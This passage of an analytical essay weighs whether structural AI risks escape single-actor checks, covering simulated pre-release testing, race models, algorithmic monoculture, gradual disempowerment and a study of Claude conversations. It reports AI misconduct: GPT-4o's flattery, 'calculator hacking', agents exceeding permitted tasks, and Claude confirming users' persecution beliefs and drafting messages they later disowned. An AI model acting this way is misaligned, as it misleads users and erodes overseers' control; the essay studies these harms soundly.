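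Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using records of the original session and a copy of the code. When another model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its own employees' coding work for this, so the method can also inform decisions about internal deployment.

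OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. The table shows the arithmetic for a simulation of a million replies, on the generous assumption that the graders catch every failure.

| True failure rate | Chance that the simulation contains at least one failure | Expected failures in a billion real replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
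| 1 in 200,000 | 99% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 100 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 200,000, the simulation would produce about five failures, enough to reveal the problem but too few to measure it well. Testers could oversample conversations in which failures are likely and correct for this in the estimate, but that helps only if they can guess which conversations those are. OpenAI still recommends adversarial tests for rare and severe dangers.

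Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities the old model lacked. A criminal who found that model useless for hacking may have stopped asking, and would come back when a better one appeared. The main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Outsiders can't repeat the study with the same data. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

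OpenAI had already tried the GPT-4o update on real users but had no measure of flattery, so even a perfect copy of real use might not have caught the problem. The new audit does look for problems that nobody has listed in advance, but calculator hacking is the only one it is known to have found. It is also the only new problem that Williams and colleagues know of in the releases they studied. The graders judge one reply at a time, so an agreeable answer may look harmless to them even if hundreds like it would gradually cut a person off from anyone who disagrees.

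## Structural causes: when changing one actor changes little

According to premise 4, changing one actor changes little in structural cases. This is true when many actors could each cause the harm, or when somebody would soon replace anyone who stopped. It is often false when only a few actors matter, particularly if they respond to one another's caution. The premise is directly relevant to checks before release because each check restrains one company.

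### Two directions of influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished "structure's effect on AI" from "AI's effect on structure". Anyone applying the one-agent test has to look at different people in each case.

Structure affects AI when existing incentives influence how people build, release or use AI systems. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* mentions incentives to publish. Researchers whose reputations depend on publication may release a model, or the technique for training it, which other people then use to produce misinformation. Stopping one researcher from publishing would do little if many others had the same reasons to publish.

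AI affects structure when it changes the conditions in which people make decisions about something else. For instance, it might make coordination within companies easier, which would favour large companies and lead to more monopolistic markets. This could happen without anyone being malicious or careless, and the people best placed to reduce the harm may not work on AI. A competition authority could act on the monopolies. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's missile scenario, a government might hide its missiles better or negotiate with its rival without changing any AI system.

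*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adds harmful feedback loops between the two directions. For example, a company might automate its decisions to keep up with competitors, which would put more pressure on the competitors to automate theirs.

### A perspective or a category

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone) treats structure as a perspective that people can take on any risk, by asking which incentives make competent, well-meaning actors more likely to cause harm. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. They would ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other interventions. Premise 4 then becomes a matter of degree.

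Clarke later had doubts about the terminology. After a commenter objected to the essay calling the Uber crash an accident, Clarke replied that the categories mostly added a confusing abstraction. Harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mix of all three. Calling a harm structural when it comes "mostly" from incentives doesn't help much, because nobody has explained how to measure "mostly".

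Researchers at Google DeepMind have built the one-agent test into a definition. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how a developer might prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that matches highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dafoe is one of the co-authors. They describe four areas of risk:

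- Misuse, in which a user sets out to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes, in which the system doesn't know that its outputs will cause harm.
- Structural risks, which arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and which nobody could have prevented "simply by changing one person's behaviour", one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

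This definition makes premise 4 close to true automatically, because a harm that one agent could have prevented does not count as structural. The factual question is how many harms meet the definition. The test also differs slightly from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, which concerns the chance of harm. One company's caution might halve the chance of a disaster without ruling it out. Shah and colleagues say their four areas overlap and leave some risks out, so they don't treat structural risk as an exclusive category either.

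Later, the paper describes structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI system intends and whose causes develop so slowly that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. This description fits one of the paper's examples, the spread of AI companions that distract people from their friends. It fits the Cuban Missile Crisis less well, because the rivalry behind the crisis had lasted for years but the leaders had only days to prevent a war.

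Shah and colleagues concentrate their plan on misuse and misalignment. They call structural risks a much bigger category, but leave them out because each one may need its own solution and because a developer can do less about risks that require new norms or institutions. They also leave out mistakes, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

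These are sensible priorities for a developer, but a government that copied them would neglect the risks it is best placed to reduce. Structure also affects the risks that Shah and colleagues do cover. They want the industry to agree on standards because competition could otherwise lead to a race to the bottom on safety. Such a race would also weaken protection against misuse and misalignment. Conversely, they expect better alignment techniques to let governments require models to meet standards that are hard to specify exactly.

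### Processes that persist whoever takes part

Changing a single agent may achieve little, partly because others will do the same thing in its place. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes processes that tend to continue regardless of which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. The person at the front may change several times without changing the group's destination. Critch notes that persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person to stay away.

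Critch's main example is a story he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, and humans gradually lose the ability to understand or stop them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs to software before managers do, but the story ends the same way. He attributes this to competitive pressure, which rewards faster production no matter who automates first.

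Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and comments as tkgilbert, calls a process "agent-agnostic" when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain its major decisions better than particular agents do. In a market, he would check for monopolies, unions or effective regulation before considering what any one firm might do.

Critch regards explanations that focus on agents and those that focus on the process as complementary. Focusing on agents means trying to give every AI system and company a strong preference against harming humanity. Focusing on the process means trying to reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to interact. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary. He also imagines two countries that threaten each other with massive retaliation and use AI to monitor each other's weapons, until a malfunction starts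 a war. More reliable detection would make such a war less likely, and so would relying less on threats.

The Production Web is a hypothetical story that Critch wrote so that somebody always takes the next step. It explains how replacement could work but gives no evidence of how often it happens. A shop that closes on a busy street may be replaced within weeks, but a company that trains the most capable AI models could take much longer to replace because it needs specialised staff and a great deal of computing power.

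In a third version of the story, some governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, while others adopt looser rules and attract their business. The strict countries then relax their own rules or lose influence. This is a difficulty for structural remedies, because a national law can change the incentives of every company in a country but is still one actor's decision in a competition between countries. Whether changing "one agent" matters therefore depends partly on whether the agent is a person, a company or a state. At Uber, replacing one engineer might have made little difference to the test car, but a different decision by the company could have prevented Elaine Herzberg's death.

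### How the number of actors matters

A simple calculation shows when premise 4 holds. Suppose *n* actors act independently, and each has a probability *p* of triggering the same harm. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Actors | Total risk | Risk after removing one | Risk after halving everyone's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 actors at 2% each | 63.6% | 62.8% | 39.5% |
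| 3 actors at 30% each | 65.7% | 51.0% | 38.6% |
| 1 actor at 50% and 49 at 0.5% each | 60.9% | 21.8% (removing the riskiest) | 33.7% |

With 50 equal actors, removing one lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point. A rule that halves every actor's chance of causing harm lowers it far more. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche is an example.

With three actors, removing one lowers the risk by almost 15 points. Halving everyone's chance would still achieve more, but it may also be much harder. The third case again has 50 actors, but one of them poses most of the danger, and stopping that one lowers the risk more than halving everyone's chance. The premise therefore holds only if there are many actors and they are about equally dangerous.

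If a new company with the same 30 per cent chance replaces one that leaves, the total returns to 65.7 per cent. But the calculation may also understate the effect of changing one company, because it assumes that the companies' risks are independent. One company's accident might frighten the others into taking more care, or its withdrawal might make them feel safer about slowing down.

Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so the dangers that only those models pose look more like the second row, and harms that people can cause with cheap, widely available models more like the first.

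### A model of a race

The actors in the table don't react to one another, but competitors do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of several teams that race to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
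3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions always slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

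In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

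*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams or more enmity raises the risk, while a larger *μ* lowers it because skill then matters more to the outcome than skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas with *μ* set to 1.

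| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When everyone knows everything, the leading team can judge exactly how cautious it can be, and it takes few precautions if a rival is close behind. Its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. But the rows with lower enmity show that public knowledge is not always worse than private knowledge.

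In another exception, more teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. It falls because only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions only once, so nobody has to check whether a rival is still holding back. Real companies make such choices repeatedly, so the benefits of ignorance in that model may not apply to them. Fudenberg and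 Koh also found that firms race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

### One careful team

Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions can be used to calculate what happens when one team decides to be careful regardless of its rivals, though they did not do this calculation themselves. If two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 know nothing about capabilities, each has a safety level of 50 per cent at equilibrium, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

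If one team takes every precaution and the other carries on as before, the careful team wins only one time in eight. The risk of disaster therefore falls only to about 44 per cent, as one would expect from premise 4. But the rival no longer has to skip so many precautions to stay ahead. If it knows about the other team's caution and chooses its best response, it raises its safety level to about 82 per cent, and the risk falls to 12 per cent.

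With five teams, one team's caution makes almost no difference if the other four carry on as before. Even if they adjust, the risk falls only from 80 to about 75 per cent, because they are still racing against one another. So a single actor can matter a great deal in a race between two teams but very little in a race between five. The careful team also has to convince its rivals that it will stay careful. Once a rival relaxes, the careful team could improve its own prospects by cutting precautions again, and a rival that expects this has less reason to relax.

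There is some experimental evidence that people respond this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round.

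The hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and players' appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when behind, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

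The researchers found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again on new participants. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but the experiment can't show how much unsafe behaviour competition caused, because it had no group that developed technology without a competitor. The response to an opponent's last move is still relevant to premise 4. If recklessness spreads from one player to another, restraint may too, and then changing one actor changes more than that actor's own share of the risk.

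### When competition rewards safety

Race models are usually built on the assumption that safety slows developers down and brings them no advantage. One reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay objected that many customers pay extra for safety, for example in cars and baby products, and that companies advertise it. Sometimes buyers don't want more safety. The reader pointed out that only 2 per cent of buyers took seat belts when Ford offered them as a $27 option. The reader still expected competition to make AI less safe, because AI endangers people who neither make nor buy it.

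Dafoe replied that by "safety" he meant only the part that doesn't also help a company win. Competition will encourage any kind of safety that customers reward. But companies in a closer contest will put more into winning and less into everything else, including the kinds of safety that customers don't reward. He thought this could happen even when the danger falls only on the competitors, since a person may rationally accept more risk to keep up. Players in the race experiment often chose unsafe development even though they alone bore the risk of a setback.

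Dafoe's definition makes his claim easier to defend but less informative. If "safety" means the part that competition doesn't reward, it is hardly surprising that competition reduces it. The definition leaves open how much of AI safety falls into that part. An AI agent that goes beyond its permitted tasks is a nuisance to the business that uses it, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to fix this. But users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o, at least in the trial before its launch, so competition for their approval would have favoured this fault.

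*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes three incentives for companies in other industries to make safe products. Customers avoid products they know to be unsafe, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell and colleagues thought all three might be too weak for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, particularly when even specialists struggle to explain its decisions. And a company has too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders, such as pedestrians endangered by a car's faulty brakes, if nobody makes it pay for that harm.

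Askell and colleagues also questioned whether arriving first is valuable. A later company can learn from the leader's research, and it knows more about the market and the rules it will face. If these advantages are large, a company loses less by taking its time. Companies may also be competing to stay ahead indefinitely rather than to reach a fixed endpoint. They therefore described their analysis as covering more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

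A leader with a comfortable margin has less reason to trade safety for speed. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the same result when all competitors know one another's capabilities. Dafoe made a similar point, measuring competitive pressure by how much a little more effort would improve a competitor's chance of winning. That pressure is greatest when rivals are level, and very small when one of them is far ahead or luck decides the outcome. The same company might therefore be careful one year and hurried the next, with no change in its managers' values.

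The conduct of AI companies in 2026 only partly fits this picture. Anthropic's trial wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law to require, and competitive pressure is a natural explanation. But a company might also start a trial with a short wait to see how much it loses by waiting, or favour a law partly because it would slow its rivals.

Companies also sometimes held back without such a law, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did with the training of its next model. They evidently had some room to be careful despite competition, though their recent security incidents gave them other reasons to slow down. How much these decisions reduced the total risk depends on what their rivals did with the extra time. Rivals might have tested their own models for longer if they felt less hurried, or less if they saw a chance to take the lead.

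## Diffuse and delayed harm

According to premise 5, structural effects are diffuse and delayed, so there is no moment just before the harm when someone could prevent it. "Diffuse and delayed" describes many of AI's effects quite well, but it doesn't follow that no such moment exists. A harm can touch millions of people, or take twenty years to appear, and still come from one place where somebody could have stopped it. Delay usually makes that place harder to find but doesn't remove it, though acting there may have become very difficult by the time anyone finds it.

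### Diffuse in effect, diffuse in origin, delayed

A harm can be diffuse in effect, when it consists of many small losses, or diffuse in origin, when many people each contribute a little to it. Climate change from car exhaust, one of Dafoe's examples, is diffuse in both ways and delayed, but each of these three features can occur alone.

| Example | Diffuse in effect | Diffuse in origin | Delayed | Where someone could act |
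|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factory leaks a slow poison into a village well, and the villagers fall seriously ill twenty years later | No | No | Yes | At the factory's waste pipe |
| A bank's faulty software overcharges ten million customers by a pound each in one night | Yes | No | No | In a test of the software |
| Thousands of strangers each send one woman an insulting message on the same evening | No | Yes | No | At the platform that delivers the messages |
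| Car exhaust warms the climate | Yes | Yes | Yes | At many points, such as fuel taxes and engine standards |

The factory's owner could have closed the pipe at any time in those twenty years, but had no reason to unless somebody suspected the waste. The bank could have caught its error with an ordinary test, but it may have little incentive to test carefully because hardly anyone goes to court over a pound. Of the first three examples, only the insults fail the one-agent test if the agent is a single contributor, since stopping one sender leaves thousands of others. Even then, every message passes through the same platform.

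### Ten employers and one model

Some harms would not show up in any test that a single deployer could run. Suppose ten employers screen job applicants with software, and each wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the qualified ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they all use one model that makes the same errors everywhere, the chance is 20 per cent.

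Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, nearly every qualified applicant is accepted somewhere, but if they all make the same errors, all ten reject the same fifth of applicants. An employer that audits its own hiring finds a 20 per cent error rate either way, and the average qualified applicant still gets two wrong rejections.

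The harm grows unevenly as more employers adopt the shared model:

| Employers using the shared model | Qualified applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 10 million |
| Five | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Nine | 1 in 25 |
| All ten | 1 in 5 |

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, define outcome homogenisation as the extent to which particular people or groups get the same result from different systems. In hiring, measuring it requires following the same applicants across employers. Bommasani and colleagues expect it to increase even when systems share only components, such as training data, so ten employers using different products might still reject many of the same people.

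No employer can see this harm in its own records, but the company that sells the model can reduce it. If the company cut the model's error rate to 10 per cent, the share of qualified applicants shut out everywhere would fall to 10 per cent too. An accuracy test before release might prompt that improvement, but the test couldn't predict how many people the model would shut out, because that depends on how many employers buy it later.

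### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Employers may converge on one model simply because it is more accurate than their own staff. Researchers call this convergence algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can hurt the employers themselves, even if nothing unexpected ever happens. Their model has two firms that each hire one person:

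1. Every applicant has a true value, which is the same for both firms but unknown to them.
2. Each firm ranks the applicants with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, mistakes included.
3. The firms take turns in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

When both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent opinion. But the firm also does badly if it keeps its evaluator while its rival uses the algorithm, because the rival is then more likely to hire the best applicant.

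A small calculation of this kind shows the trap. Suppose that three applicants are worth 200, 100 and 0. Each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a human evaluator half as likely to produce a ranking, and the algorithm 0.46 times as likely. The evaluator then puts the best applicant first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

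| | Its rival uses a human evaluator | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses a human evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and average 123.6, when they would have averaged 124.1 with their own evaluators. A firm that tried the algorithm before its rival did would see its results improve to 127.7 and would reasonably conclude that the trial had succeeded.

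Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions on the rankings, some algorithm will produce this trap no matter how accurate the human evaluators are. A much better algorithm avoids the trap, and a perfect one would find the firms the best two applicants, worth 150 on average.

The loss in the example is only about half a per cent. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked how large it could become with any number of firms and sources of advice. They found that when no firm can gain by switching its source, the firms together still get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement.

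The proof compares the actual arrangement with the best one. In the actual arrangement, some of the people a firm would hire in the best one are hired first by another firm. If these people account for at least half of the best total value, the firms together have already captured that half. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available to firms that switch to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

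This is reassuring for employers, but the total leaves out what happens to applicants whom everyone rejects. The guarantee also assumes that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. Shared prejudice against some group could break that assumption. The guarantee weakens as such bias grows, and it disappears if there is no limit on the bias.

### Gradual disempowerment

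The hiring model does its damage as soon as enough employers use it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a much slower harm, in which humanity loses control of its future although no AI system ever seizes power. They argue in six steps:

1. The economy, culture and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because the systems need human work and thought.
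3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies can use economic power to shape laws, for instance, and then use the laws to gain more economic power.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps for good.

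The argument depends mostly on its second step. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas found it worthwhile to provide it, and because she earned the money by being useful to somebody else. Kulveit and colleagues think that people underestimate this dependence because they have never seen an economy without it. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would similarly have less reason to listen to its citizens.

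People could lose economic influence to AI without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to a faster competitor. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. People may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would speed up their replacement. In the milder version, people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, and rapid growth may hide the change. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

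*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, raises some of the most direct objections. It argues that when wages disappear, somebody still owns the companies and the computers. If those owners are human, they still have an income, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earn. Wealth would be concentrated in a few human hands to an extreme degree, which is bad but leaves some humans in charge. The leaders of a few governments and companies could also ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes offer only a guess at the chance that everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI, putting it at about a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

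It is also unclear, according to the notes, whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss, since well-aligned systems might govern better than people do. But competition could still leave most people powerless without anyone deliberately seizing power. The notes describe this scenario as more convincing if AI is slightly misaligned, for example because customers prefer flattering systems and companies stop paying for honest ones.

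For premise 5, the objection about timing matters most. According to the notes, a slow harm gives people time to understand it and respond later with better knowledge and better AI. This would reverse the premise, because delay would provide more chances to act. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, because the companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and voters who might stop them.

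Slow-moving harm gives people time to respond only if they can tell what is happening and still have the power to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military AI, small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. It suggests tracking human control over long periods to catch the decline early, but adds that researchers still lack a clear definition of what they would be tracking.

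### Small harms that build up to a collapse

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any dramatic event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a path that is slow at first and ends abruptly. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a collapse that nobody can reverse. She contrasts it with the usual "decisive" story, in which one superintelligent system causes the catastrophe. The process has four stages:

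1. Different AI systems cause local harm, such as fraud, job losses or intrusive surveillance.
2. Each harm spreads through the institutions connected to it.
3. The harms meet and reinforce one another. People who no longer trust the news, for example, are harder to calm in a financial panic.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, and a shock that it would once have absorbed brings it down.

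Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. After years of faked videos and propaganda, they distrust official advice. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

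One of two objections Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

The other objection is that nobody could track so many small effects or predict their sum. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity makes the hypothesis more realistic and is a reason to build better monitoring. She may be right, but the people doing the monitoring need to know which level of damage is dangerous, and she leaves open how to set such thresholds.

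In her story, someone could still stop the cyberattack at the last step. This would be well worth doing, but society would be just as fragile when the next shock came. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly treats gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the people in both scenarios are far too passive. In his reading, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier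 workers did, and that Europe, China and the United States will probably adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

This is a good reason to doubt that the whole world would move in one direction without resistance. It is less clear that the resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states with AI-enhanced security forces to be harder to overthrow. Even so, protest could expose a diffuse harm long before researchers agree on how to measure it.

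### A study of Claude conversations

Researchers have started to look for small losses of human control in ordinary use of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

By one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. For example, a person who relies on satellite navigation isn't disempowered just because she can no longer steer by the stars.

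A transcript seldom shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three dangers: the AI distorting the user's beliefs, making moral judgements for her, and taking over decisions that depend on her values. It also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a personal crisis or emotional attachment to the AI.

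| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Severe potential to take over moral judgements, or to take over actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

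In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users word for word and advised them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending what Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

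Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The researchers also looked at conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any model, because different kinds of users may have begun to leave feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more. Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average, so a company that trains its models to please users may make the problem worse.

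The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow one person for a year to see whether small effects added up. A user who regrets Claude's advice may never return to say so, so the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The study also can't show whether people are losing influence over the economy or the state, which is the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

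Even so, the study weakens premise 5. The harm it measures is spread thinly over a great many people, and testing one conversation at a time would miss the pattern. But the harm comes from a single company's product. Anthropic could see the pattern because it held all the conversations, and it can try to change the behaviour in its next model.

### Young workers and the problem of attribution

Jobs are harder to study than chats, because no company holds all the records and many other things affect employment. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August update of research at Stanford, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but it did not find a general loss of jobs.

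AI is an obvious possible cause, since a firm that uses it for simple tasks may need fewer beginners. But remote work could produce the same pattern. People can do many of the most exposed jobs, such as programming, from home, and a firm whose staff rarely meet may prefer experienced recruits because beginners are hard to train at a distance. Both causes could also be at work, and one could strengthen the other.

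Researchers could try to separate the effects of AI and remote work on young workers by looking at jobs that are exposed to AI but can't be done from home. If young receptionists fared as badly as young programmers, remote work would explain less of the gap. If only jobs that can be done from home were affected, AI would seem a less likely cause. This comparison takes years of data, and AI and working habits keep changing in the meantime.

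A graduate who receives no offer can't tell from her own experience whether the job went to a machine, to someone older or to nobody. The manager who decided not to recruit that year may not know either, because he never had to choose between a particular person and a particular AI system. In this part of the labour market, the harm consists largely of jobs that employers never advertised.

In his working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that regulators should study how several causes work together over time instead of looking for the one model that caused a given harm. He warns that a rule aimed at one cause may only move the harm somewhere less visible. He bases this on the general theory of complex systems and doesn't measure how often harm moves in this way. But his advice suits the young workers' case, where a government that acted on AI alone might leave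 much of the gap in place.

The public may react to layoffs before economists establish what caused them. Jedlička points out that the political reaction depends less on the actual cause than on whom the public blames. Uncertainty about the cause could therefore lead to action that is too early or aimed at the wrong target, as well as to inaction.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why societies so often act late. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it will need. By the time its effects are plain, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

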